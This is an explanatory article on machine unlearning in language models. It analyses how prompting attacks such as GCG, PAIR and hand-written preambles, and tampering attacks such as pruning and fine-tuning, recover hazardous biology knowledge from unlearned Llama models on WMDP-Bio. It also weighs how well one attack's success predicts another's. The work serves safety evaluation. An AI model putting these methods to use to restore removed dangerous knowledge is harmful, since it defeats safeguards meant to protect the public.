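# How well success against one attack on an unlearned language model predicts success against others

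## What it means for one attack to predict another

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a finished language model while leaving its other abilities unchanged. The knowledge might be a copyrighted book, somebody's private details, or biology that could help build a weapon. Retraining from scratch on filtered text would remove the knowledge more reliably, but this is rarely affordable for a large model. A model that has been through unlearning is called an unlearned model. The name means only that the model no longer shows the knowledge, which may still be in its weights.

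Researchers attack an unlearned model to test whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only hid it. They reword the questions, disturb the model's internal computation or train it a little more, and see whether the knowledge comes back. Nobody can run every possible attack, so evaluators need to know whether the result of one predicts the results of the others.

Unlearning works from two bodies of text: a forget set, whose knowledge is to go, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as one minimisation over the model's parameters $\theta$:

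$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The term $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from what it learned from the forget set, $\ell_r$ falls as its behaviour on the retain set gets closer to the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Methods differ mostly in the forget term. Gradient difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) moves the model's internal activations on that text towards a random vector. Other methods train the model to reply that it doesn't know. A model can reach a low value of the formula while the knowledge remains hidden in its weights.

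### What a score on WMDP-Bio measures

The usual measure is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) collects expert-written questions on knowledge that precedes or is closely related to what a weapon-maker would need, so that the test would reveal little dangerous information. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest score. The conference version of the paper reports 3,668 questions across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, while another version reports 4,157, of which 1,520 concern biology.

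Li and colleagues' unlearning method appeared to work on the small open model Zephyr-7B. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Recovery is the rise in the unlearned model's score after an attack, in percentage points. An attack that raised this model's biology score from 29.3% to 49.3% would have a recovery of 20 points.

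A wrong answer to a four-option question is weak evidence of ignorance. Fan and colleagues put one biology question to two unlearned models, one made with RMU and one with NPO (negative preference optimisation, which treats the forget text as a response to avoid). Both models switched from the correct option B to option D, so they received the same score. When allowed to answer freely, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment and the RMU model wrote an irrelevant sentence. NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters together, whereas RMU had kept roughly the original pattern but changed the order. A score near 25% may therefore come from lost knowledge, from reshuffled preferences or from a model that can hardly write any more. The score also depends on how the question is asked. The *WMDP* test in Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation library, requires the model to write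 its chosen letter in a fixed format, and a model that produces gibberish could presumably score well below the guessing rate there.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, identifies a faulty assumption behind methods that change the weights, which is that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this assumption in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They define a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the correct answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had really removed this fact, the model's weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949.

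Their experiment splits independent facts into two parts, T and V, so that V cannot be inferred from T. The researchers unlearn both, retrain the model on T alone, and then test it on V. Any knowledge of V that returns must have remained in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, retraining brought accuracy on V to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every unlearning method they tried that had not badly damaged the model elsewhere. They also checked that retraining on T was not teaching the model the answers to V. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored no higher than 31.2% on V after training on T.

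The 88% slightly overstates the attack's success because it is a ratio of raw accuracies, which include correct guesses. Against an original score of 64%, pure guessing already gives a ratio of 39%. The number of points recovered is a clearer measure. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same kind of split on WMDP-Bio with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. RMU lowered the model's score from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining raised it to 49.8%, recovering 23.1 of the 37.3 points lost.

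Xiao and colleagues also offer a reason why retraining reverses unlearning so easily. A model's internal activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning makes most of its change along those few directions, and retraining reverses the change fastest along the same ones. In their simplified analysis, $T_r$ steps of retraining reverse a share of about $1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$ of the change along direction $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. A few steps are therefore enough to reverse most of the change along directions with large variance.

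### The attacks, and the access each needs

A prompting attack changes only the model's input text. It can use a hand-written preamble or a string of odd tokens that a search algorithm assembled. Some of these algorithms follow the model's gradients, so they need the weights of that model or a similar one during the search, but anyone who can type to the model can use the finished prompt.

Every other attack here is a tampering attack, which changes the model's activations or weights. An activation attack adds an optimised disturbance of limited size to the embeddings (the vectors into which the model converts its input) or to a hidden layer while the model runs, without changing the weights. The attacker has to alter the running computation, which in practice requires a copy of the model.

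In-domain fine-tuning is brief further training on text from the field of the forgotten knowledge. Researchers call it relearning when the text comes from the forget set. In-domain fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model without having them. Unrelated fine-tuning requires the same access but uses text unrelated to the forgotten subject, such as encyclopedia articles or arithmetic problems. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own business may bring back some of the knowledge by accident.

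Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least to the model's output, and quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Both require access to the weights, and both are routine for people who run open models on modest hardware. Neither gives the model new text to learn from, so a correct answer that reappears afterwards is hard to attribute to new learning. The effect is inconsistent. When Fan and colleagues quantized NPO models to 4 bits, the measure of forgotten knowledge rose from 2.1 to 30.3 on a benchmark for forgetting books, but the score on WMDP stayed at 28%.

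### Why an evaluator wants a prediction

If a developer offers a model only through a chat window, outsiders can attack it only by prompting, but an evaluator still can't test every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. Safety depends on the largest recovery that any possible prompt can achieve. A search finds only the largest recovery among the prompts it tried, which is a lower bound. Even if a week of searching recovers nothing, an untried prompt could still recover a great deal.

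In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search for prompts that would make Yi-34B, a larger open model, answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded in under 50 steps against the original model, but against the model unlearned with RMU it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. They read this as a sign of resilience. They also trained simple classifiers on the unlearned models' activations, which picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance. But Deeb and Roger note that hand-crafted prompts later got past RMU, although it had stood up well to many automated attacks. The failed search therefore revealed little about how RMU would hold up against other attacks.

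If a developer offers a model only through a chat window, customers can't fine-tune it. Tampering with the model through a few steps of fine-tuning would still be a useful test if the results helped predict whether untried prompts would work. Researchers can't test this on attacks that don't exist yet, so they set aside a known attack, called a held-out attack, and check whether results from the other attacks predict its success. Che and colleagues did this with eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models. However, Deeb and Roger expect their retraining attack to miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so a failed retraining attack doesn't prove removal either.

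### What "predicts" can mean

$R_A(m)$ denotes the recovery that attack A achieves on model $m$. Saying that attack A predicts attack B can mean any of four claims, and evidence for one claim can be no evidence for another.

The claim that one attack predicts another may mean that their results are correlated across a set of models, so models with a high $R_A$ tend to have a high $R_B$. This correlation helps an evaluator choose between models, but it doesn't determine how large either number is.

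Saying that attack A predicts attack B may mean that A gives a conservative estimate, with $R_A(m) \geq R_B(m)$ for each individual model $m$. This helps an evaluator decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The inequality is an observed regularity, not a theorem, because the comparison can only include prompts that someone has run.

A more ambitious approach is to use regression to forecast $R_B$, in points, for a model on which only A has been run. The evaluator fits a formula on models that have results for both attacks, then applies it to the new model. An attack that nobody has invented has no results to fit, so the evaluator has to fit the formula to a held-out attack and hope that the unknown one behaves like it.

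The remaining claim, about protection, is that training a model to withstand A also makes it better at withstanding B. Unlike the other three claims, which describe models as they are, this one describes the effect of changing a model, so it takes a different experiment to support it.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three unlearned models undergo a prompting attack and a fine-tuning attack, with two hypothetical sets of results for the fine-tuning attack.

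| Recovery, in points | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning, version A | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Fine-tuning, version B | 36 | 33 | 30 |

In version A, fine-tuning success is an upper bound on prompting success for every model, and it also ranks the models correctly by their vulnerability to prompting. In version B, it still exceeds prompting success by at least 22 points on every model, but an evaluator who used it to pick the model safest against prompting would pick Model 3, which is the least safe. Because the bound holds in both versions, an evaluator can't infer the ranking from it.

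An attack can also rank the models correctly without giving an upper bound on what prompting recovers. An attack that recovered 1, 4 and 7 points would put the three models in the right order but understate recovery under prompting for each. Even a valid bound can be of little use. If the evaluator's limit is 10 points, all three models pass under prompting but would fail under fine-tuning.

Regression gives a different result again, because a formula fitted on Models 1 and 2 forecasts Model 3 exactly in both versions. In version A, prompting equals fine-tuning minus 28, and in version B it equals 38 minus fine-tuning. Even the reversed order is therefore useful to someone who knows that it is reversed. Neither formula can predict the effect of a defence. If a developer hardens Model 3 in version A until fine-tuning recovers only 10 points, the formula forecasts a prompting recovery of −18,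 which is absurd. The hardening may not have changed prompting recovery at all.

### Correlation, and the models it needs

The usual measure of correlation is Pearson's. It runs from −1 to +1 and says how closely the points lie to a straight line when each model is a point with one attack's recovery on each axis:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

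The correlation $r$ depends only on how far each recovery is from the average for that attack. Adding 28 points to every fine-tuning result doesn't change $r$, so an evaluator can't tell from a correlation whether one attack recovers more than another. Version A has $r = +1$ and version B has $r = -1$.

Rank correlation compares the order of the results and ignores the distances between them. If fine-tuning recovered 30, 31 and 60 points on the three models, its rank correlation with prompting would still be +1, but Pearson's correlation would drop to about 0.88 because the points would no longer lie on a straight line. Rank correlation suits an evaluator who only wants to know which model is weakest, and one model with an extreme result affects it less than it affects Pearson's.

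Both measures need models that differ in how much each attack recovers. If fine-tuning recovered 33 points on all three models, that would still bound what prompting recovers, but there would be no order to compare, and Pearson's formula would divide zero by zero. Small differences are hardly more useful, because a gap of a point or two between models may be chance. A model guessing at random on 1,520 four-option questions scores within about two points of 25% in 95% of attempts. The number of models also matters, since three models fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Eight snapshots from a single training run are weaker evidence than eight separately made models, because the snapshots share most of their training.

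Attack results can also correlate because the models in a study were unlearned to different degrees. Suppose the original model scores 64%. A snapshot from early in unlearning that still scores 60% has about 4 points to regain, whatever the attack, while one that scores 27% has 37. If a study includes both kinds of snapshot, the results of almost any two attacks that work at all will correlate, because each attack recovers more where more is missing. That correlation would be real, but it wouldn't help an evaluator predict which of two thoroughly unlearned models will better resist prompts.

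## Sixty-five unlearned models and eleven attacks: which attacks succeed together

Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and compared which attacks succeeded on the same models. They made 64 of these models by applying eight unlearning methods and saving eight checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) at even intervals during each training run. The other is a public model from the inventors of one of the methods. They measured recovery on WMDP-Bio for each pair of attack and model, 715 in all.

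In this grid, prompting attacks succeeded and failed on mostly the same models. Tampering attacks followed this pattern less closely, and fine-tuning on biology text followed it least. How much an evaluator can infer from this depends on how the researchers made the models, because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other and differ mainly in how much knowledge they have lost.

### The eight unlearning methods and their score

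Each method trained on 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set and a retain set of up to 1,600 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The methods include gradient difference, RMU, and RMU+LAT, a variant of RMU that adds latent adversarial training. During unlearning, an adversary disturbs the model's hidden activations on the forget text, so the unlearning has to withstand this interference.

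RepNoise (representation noising) makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise. RR (representation rerouting) turns them at right angles to their original direction. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to write about the subject like someone who doesn't know it. PB&J (PullBack & proJect) looks for projections of the activations that do the most damage on the forget text while changing the output on other text as little as possible. TAR (tamper attack resistance) simulates a short fine-tuning attack at every training step and trains the model to withstand it. The 65th model is also a TAR model.

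The researchers chose the training settings so that unlearning would advance gradually over the eight checkpoints, which is why many of the 65 models are only half unlearned.

To compare the models, the researchers gave each one an unlearning score, which rewards lost biology knowledge and penalises lost general ability. For an original model $M$ and an unlearned model $M'$, it is

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M') = \frac{[S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(M')] - [S_{\text{utility}}(M) - S_{\text{utility}}(M')]}{S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(\text{rand})}$$

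$S_{\text{WMDP}}$ is the score on WMDP-Bio, and "rand" stands for a model that guesses. $S_{\text{utility}}$ is a weighted average of three general tests. MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, counts for half, and the multiple-choice exams MMLU and AGIEval count for a quarter each. MT-Bench gets the most weight because it is the only test of the three that detects when a model can no longer write properly. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses on biology but has lost nothing else scores 1.

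The best RR checkpoint's biology score fell by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26, while its general ability fell by only about 0.01. The difference between these losses is 0.43. Dividing it by 0.45, the loss that would have brought the biology score down to the guessing rate, gives an unlearning score of 0.96. Gradient difference lowered the biology score to 0.25, but its best checkpoint has an unlearning score of only 0.17 because it produced almost no coherent text. The best TAR checkpoint had the same problem and scored 0.09.

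### The eleven attacks

In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

| Attack | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Prompting | Swaps tokens in a prompt, guided by the model's gradients |
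| AutoPrompt | Prompting | Runs a similar gradient-guided search over tokens |
| BEAST | Prompting | Builds a string of tokens guided by perplexity, without gradients |
| PAIR | Prompting | Has a second language model revise an added text after seeing how well it worked |
| Human prompt | Prompting | Puts a hand-written preamble before the questions |
| Embedding attack | Tampering | Adds a disturbance of limited size to the embeddings |
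| Latent attack | Tampering | Adds such a disturbance at the fifth hidden layer |
| Pruning | Tampering | Deletes the 15% of weights that contribute least |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains LoRA matrices on Wikitext |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains LoRA matrices on biology text |
| Full fine-tuning | Tampering | Trains all the weights on biology text |

Every attack had to work for all questions at once. A search that can choose a different prompt for each question may force the model to output the right letter even if the model lacks the knowledge. If one prompt raises the score on hundreds of questions it was not optimised for, that is better evidence that the model still has the knowledge. Apart from fine-tuning, the attacks that needed examples used 64 questions that the researchers had set aside from the test.

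An attack can raise a model's score without recovering unlearned knowledge. The best prompting attack raised the score of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had not undergone unlearning, from 70% to 75%. Some prompts apparently make the model better at taking the exam, which could also explain a gain of a few points on an unlearned model.

The results for the two in-domain fine-tuning attacks, LoRA and full, are each averaged over several runs. Some runs used text from the forget set, which makes them relearning attacks, and others used harmless biology text. According to the paper's main text, all fine-tuning stayed within 16 training steps and 128 examples, but the appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The LoRA runs took 16 or 50 steps, and the full runs took between 1 and 25. If the two attacks succeed on different models, the difference in steps could be as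 much the reason as the difference in which weights were trained.

Unrelated fine-tuning used Wikitext, which was also the retain set. Unlearning had already trained the models to behave normally on this text, so another 50 steps on it may have disturbed them less than 50 steps on text such as legal contracts.

The researchers also tried prompts filled with many worked examples and prompts translated into other languages. Neither recovered anything consistently, so they left both out. This was reasonable for a benchmark of attacks, but it means the correlations describe only attacks that work at least sometimes.

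### How closely the recoveries correlate

Across the 65 models, the correlations between pairs of prompting attacks range from 0.78 to 0.97, so a straight-line prediction from one attack's results accounts for 61% to 94% of the variation in another's. An evaluator who has run one of these attacks therefore has a good idea of which of these models would do badly under another.

Tampering attacks have weaker and more varied correlations, even with each other. Che and colleagues give the coefficients for individual tampering attacks only as labels on their plots. In words, they name four tampering attacks whose recovery tends to rise with that of the best prompting attack: the embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and unrelated fine-tuning. LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text are not among them. One figure caption describes "fine-tuning" as correlated with prompting without specifying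 the kind, but the main text makes clear that this is fine-tuning on unrelated text.

The same study also found that in-domain fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 models. That result compares the size of the recoveries, but it does not show whether the models that recover more under fine-tuning also recover more under prompting. The evidence here that fine-tuning success correlates with prompting success comes mainly from fine-tuning on unrelated text.

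The researchers repeated the comparison with a prompting attack that the UK AI Security Institute had developed privately. The authors from the institute knew how it worked, but the others had no access to it. The correlations with tampering were weaker, but recovery by pruning and by unrelated fine-tuning still correlated with recovery by the new attack. This is better evidence than another published prompting attack would have given, because nobody building the unlearned models could have prepared for it. However, the test used the same 65 models, so any peculiarity of the collection would affect both comparisons.

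They also tested the models on the institute's own assessment of dual-use biology. Scores on it correlate with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64, so a model that does well on one will usually do well on the other, regardless of the attack results. To allow for this, the researchers first predicted each model's result on the institute's test from its WMDP-Bio score, then checked whether tampering recovery could predict the remaining error. It mostly couldn't, though pruning and unrelated fine-tuning were again exceptions. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can help predict the results of new attacks but not necessarily the results on new tasks.

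### Which attacks group together

The researchers also grouped the attacks by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each attack in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the most similar results until one group remains. The merges form a tree in which similar attacks share a branch.

Attacks that work in similar ways mostly clustered together, but the exceptions are more useful to an evaluator. Pruning and unrelated fine-tuning were close to the gradient-free prompting attacks, although they change the weights and the prompts change only the input. LoRA and full fine-tuning differed considerably even from each other, although both use the same biology text.

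The type of access an attack needs therefore poorly predicts which models it will succeed on. One possible explanation is that pruning, training on encyclopedia articles and adding a preamble all disturb the model without supplying any biology. If a small disturbance restores the knowledge, the unlearning was presumably fragile, and other small disturbances should work too. In-domain fine-tuning can also train the model directly to answer biology questions, so it may succeed on models where the milder attacks fail. The clustering is consistent with this explanation but is not a test of it.

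### Three components for eleven attacks

Che and colleagues claim that resistance to the eleven attacks lies in a "low-dimensional" space, meaning that a few numbers per model describe nearly all the attack results. They base this on principal component analysis, a method for summarising many columns of numbers in a few.

The analysis starts from a matrix $A$ with 65 rows for the models and 11 columns for the attacks, in which $A_{ij}$ is the recovery of attack $j$ on model $i$. The researchers centred the data, which means subtracting each attack's average from its column. A positive entry then marks a model on which the attack did better than usual. They multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score $s_i$:

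$$B_{ij} = \sqrt{s_i}\,(A_{ij} - \bar{A}_j)$$

They took the square root because the next step multiplies entries from the same row together in pairs. For attacks $j$ and $k$, it computes

$$C_{jk} = \sum_i s_i\,(A_{ij} - \bar{A}_j)(A_{ik} - \bar{A}_k)$$

so each model counts in proportion to its score. The best RR checkpoint, at 0.96, has more than ten times the influence of the best TAR checkpoint, at 0.09.

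The first principal component is the combination of the eleven attacks along which the weighted models differ most. The second is the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on up to eleven. Each component has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, which measures how much the models vary along it. The first three account for 89% of the total:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{11}} = 0.89$$

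If the eleven attacks had nothing in common and varied equally, three components would account for only 3/11, or 27%, of the variance. The 89% figure therefore looks like strong evidence that the attacks exploit related weaknesses, which is how Che and colleagues interpret it. Casper (2025), one of the study's two lead authors, similarly argues in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that tampering attacks exploit common neural patterns.

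But the attacks don't vary equally. Across the best checkpoints of the eight methods, the largest recovery from tampering has a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the largest recovery from prompting about 5. If the columns keep their original scale, as the steps above imply, attacks with a wider spread contribute far more to the total variance. Suppose two attacks have a standard deviation of 12 points, the other nine have 5, and no two are correlated. The total variance is $2 \times 144 + 9 \times 25 = 513$, and the three largest components contribute $144 + 144 + 25 = 313$. Three components would then account for 61% of the variance even though success with one attack doesn't predict success with any other.

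The observed 89% is well above 61%, so the attacks do share some variation, partly because the prompting attacks correlate strongly with one another. Three components would be enough if LoRA fine-tuning varied in one way, full fine-tuning varied in another, and the other nine attacks moved roughly together. This pattern would fit the clustering, though the 89% alone doesn't establish it. The first component also separates the two in-domain fine-tuning attacks from all the others. A small number of components is therefore compatible with success at fine-tuning on biology text being a poor predictor of success at prompting.

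The researchers looked briefly for an internal property that might explain why some models resist attacks better. They measured how unlearning changed the rank of the activations on the forget text, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. The change did not correlate with resistance.

### Eight training runs are fewer than 65 models

Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so the 65 models are worth fewer than 65 separate ones, and a common rule for samples that come in groups gives an idea of how many. If $n$ observations fall into groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the similarity within a group on a scale from 0 to 1, the sample is worth about

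$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. The rule strictly applies to averages, so for correlations it is only a rough guide. With 64 models in groups of eight, a similarity of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 14 models, and a similarity of 0.9 leaves about nine.

Whether a moderate correlation is statistically significant depends on how many of the models are independent. With 65 independent models, a correlation above about 0.24 would be significant at the 5% level. The threshold rises to 0.53 with 14 models and 0.71 with eight. The correlations among prompting attacks, at 0.78 and above, exceed all three thresholds. A correlation of 0.5 between a tampering attack and a prompting attack would be highly significant with 65 independent models, but could easily be chance if the 65 points come from only eight training runs.

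Che and colleagues acknowledge this. They print p-values near zero beside many of their correlations, but explain in a footnote that the points are neither independent nor identically distributed and that the p-values are only "for geometric intuition". In the same study, they decline to draw strong conclusions about correlation from nine safety-trained models because nine is too few. A similar concern applies to the unlearned models, which come from only eight methods.

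### Models that have lost little can recover little

Similar checkpoints make a correlation less certain. A separate problem is that some checkpoints have far more knowledge left to restore than others, and a simple model shows how much correlation this alone can produce.

Let $H$ be the number of points a model has lost. This is its headroom, the most an attack could normally restore. Suppose attack A restores a share $\alpha$ of it and attack B a share $\beta$, so that $R_A = \alpha H$ and $R_B = \beta H$. Suppose also that the shares vary randomly from model to model, independently of each other and of $H$. A model that is unusually vulnerable to A is then no more likely than any other to be vulnerable to B. If the standard deviation of each share is a fraction $c$ of its average, the correlation between the two recoveries is

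$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H) + c^2\,\mathrm{E}(H^2)}$$

where $\mathrm{E}(H^2)$ is the average of the squared headroom. This is positive whenever the models differ in headroom. Take eight checkpoints that have lost 5.5, 11, 16.5 points and so on up to 44, which was the loss of the best RR checkpoint. With $c = 0.3$, the correlation comes to 0.70. If all eight had lost 44 points, it would be zero.

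Weighting by the unlearning score helps, because a checkpoint that has unlearned little has a low score and so counts for less. Che and colleagues weight the correlations this way in their plots of tampering against prompting. In the invented example, weighting lowers the correlation from 0.70 to 0.55, which is still far from zero. The range from 0.78 to 0.97 comes from their full correlation matrix, whose caption doesn't mention weighting.

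Headroom alone can't explain why in-domain fine-tuning differs from pruning and unrelated fine-tuning. It should produce a correlation for in-domain fine-tuning too, and probably a stronger one, because this attack restores most of what nearly every unlearning method removed. Yet its success correlates least with that of the other attacks.

Measurement error could produce correlations between attacks. A model's eleven recoveries are all measured from the same pre-attack score, so if that score is a point too low by chance, all eleven come out a point too high. If two attacks did nothing, and the errors in the three scores (one before the attacks and one after each) were independent and equally large, the two recoveries would have a correlation of 0.5. An error of about one point is negligible beside a 40-point recovery from fine-tuning, but it is as large as the entire recovery from prompting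 on several of the best checkpoints. If pruning and unrelated fine-tuning also recover only a few points from most models, shared error could make them appear to predict how much prompting recovers.

### The best checkpoint of each method

Comparing only models that have lost about the same amount largely avoids the headroom problem. Che and colleagues report detailed results for each method's checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. These eight models all lost 38 to 46 points, and each comes from a separate training run.

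| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | Recovery, best prompting attack | Recovery, best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 2 | 42 |
| RMU | 26% | 8 | 31 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 7 | 32 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 1 | 36 |
| ELM | 24% | 14 | 47 |
| RR | 26% | 2 | 40 |
| TAR | 28% | 1 | 8 |
| PB&J | 31% | 1 | 33 |

The correlation between the two recovery columns is about 0.41, well below the 0.71 needed for statistical significance with eight models. It also depends heavily on single models. ELM has the highest recovery in both columns, and without it the correlation drops to 0.08. TAR has the lowest recovery under tampering and ties for the lowest under prompting, but its best checkpoint barely produces coherent text. With both ELM and TAR removed, the correlation is −0.62.

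These numbers are too unreliable to show whether the real relationship is positive, negative or absent. They do show that an evaluator who used the tampering column to choose a model for a chat service could choose badly. After excluding gradient difference and TAR, which damaged the model too much to be useful, the evaluator would choose RMU, because tampering recovers the least from it. But prompts recover 8 points from RMU and only 2 from RR, which the evaluator would have ranked second to last.

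In-domain fine-tuning was most likely the best tampering attack on nearly all of these models, so the table can't show whether pruning or unrelated fine-tuning would have ranked them better. The 65-model correlations are most encouraging for those attacks, and anyone can check them on equally unlearned models, since Che and colleagues have released 64 of the 65.

All 65 models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently, so a larger check would need different starting models. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests many tampering attacks and defences with one procedure, would make it easier to collect comparable tampering results from other models. Its standard measures cover compliance with harmful requests and general ability, so a repeat of this study would also need a test of the unlearned subject and prompting attacks for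 comparison.

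## Brief fine-tuning as an upper estimate of what prompting can recover

An evaluator who can't predict which model a new prompt will break may instead use fine-tuning to estimate the most that prompting is likely to recover. For each of the 65 unlearned models, Che and colleagues compared the best of the five prompting attacks with the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning on in-domain biology text. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as prompting on 64 of them.

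Che and colleagues took the idea from safety engineering, where designers make a building strong enough to hold several times the load it should ever carry. If a model still can't answer the questions after training on biology text, a cleverly worded preamble presumably won't help it either. The analogy is imperfect because heavy and light loads strain a floor in much the same way, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights and prompting doesn't. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms. One version of their paper calls fine-tuning an empirical "upper bound" on prompting, and another uses the weaker phrase "conservative estimates".

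### Why 64 of 65 is not a guarantee

Let $P^*(m)$ be the most that any possible prompt could recover from model $m$, $\hat P(m)$ the most that the tested prompts recovered, and $\hat F(m)$ the better of the two fine-tuning results. For 64 models, the researchers observed that

$$\hat F(m) \geq \hat P(m)$$

The observed results on the 64 models don't establish the bound an evaluator wants, $\hat F(m) \geq P^*(m)$. $\hat P(m)$ can be far below $P^*(m)$, so a better prompt could overturn the result on any of these models.

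In theory, fine-tuning should be the stronger attack because, with enough training on the right text, it could match almost any prompt. Somebody who already had a successful prompt could train the model to behave as if that prompt were always present. This reasoning doesn't apply to brief fine-tuning, because an evaluator can't train the model to imitate an unknown prompt, and a few steps on biology passages may not have the same effect.

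The 65 models also come from only eight unlearning methods, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. If they were independent, a single exception would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true exception rate of up to about 7%. But an evaluator with a model made by a ninth method needs to know how often the pattern fails for new methods. Tampering recovered more than prompting on the best checkpoint from each of the eight methods, which is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

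Averaging can hide the strongest results of both prompting and fine-tuning. Unless they state otherwise, Che and colleagues report the mean result for each of the two gradient-guided prompting attacks, so the best single prompt may have recovered more than the published figure. For fine-tuning attacks on TAR, their summary gives a best recovery of 8 points, yet one of the nine settings recovered more than 10. A real attacker can keep the best attempt, so an evaluator who wants a cautious figure should use the strongest single run.

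The count also omits the margin. A tie and a 40-point lead both count as successes for fine-tuning, although after a tie, any better prompt would exceed the fine-tuning estimate.

### The scores after each kind of attack

The table uses the published scores for each method's best checkpoint. The tampering column shows the best score among all six tampering attacks, and the last column shows the margin, which is the tampering score minus the prompting score.

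| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompting attack | After best tampering attack | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 40 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 |
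| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 7 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 32 |

Tampering does better on all eight unlearned models. The scores are rounded to whole points, so each difference could be off by up to a point, which is too little to reverse even the smallest margin, TAR's 7 points.

The original model scores higher with prompting than with fine-tuning, probably because the prompts made it better at the exam while it had no unlearned biology for fine-tuning to restore. The same could happen with a model that has unlearned very little: fine-tuning might return it to about 71%, while a good prompt could raise it a few points higher. Such exceptions would matter little for safety, since the model's score would already be close to the original's before any attack. Che and colleagues give only the number of exceptions in their text, so it isn't clear whether the one model out of 65 was such a case.

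The best tampering attack raised the original model's scores by only one point, so brief fine-tuning on biology text taught it almost nothing that the test measures. Apart from TAR, the unlearned models regained 31 to 47 points. Some of this could be new learning, since they had more to learn than the original, but most of it was probably knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.

An evaluator can rely on the margins here more than on the ranking of methods. Across the eight methods, the amounts recovered by tampering and by prompting correlate only weakly, at about 0.41 on the rounded scores, and hardly at all without ELM. In 24 of the 28 possible pairs of methods, the two methods differ in how much prompting recovered. An evaluator who always chose the method with the lower recovery under tampering would pick the one more resistant to prompting in 15 of those 24 pairs, compared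 with 12 expected by chance. Seven of the 15 correct choices involve ELM, which did worst under both kinds of attack. Among the other 17 pairs, the evaluator would be right 8 times.

Rounding matters for these choices. Prompting recovered only one or two points from five of the eight models, so more precise scores could put those five in a different order.

### What the estimate adds to assuming the worst

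An evaluator can get a conservative estimate without running an attack by assuming that unlearning achieved nothing. The best prompt brought the original model to 75%, so a prompt of the same kind should bring an unlearned model to about 75% at most, unless unlearning somehow made the model better at biology. Fine-tuning therefore improves on this estimate only if its result is well below 75%.

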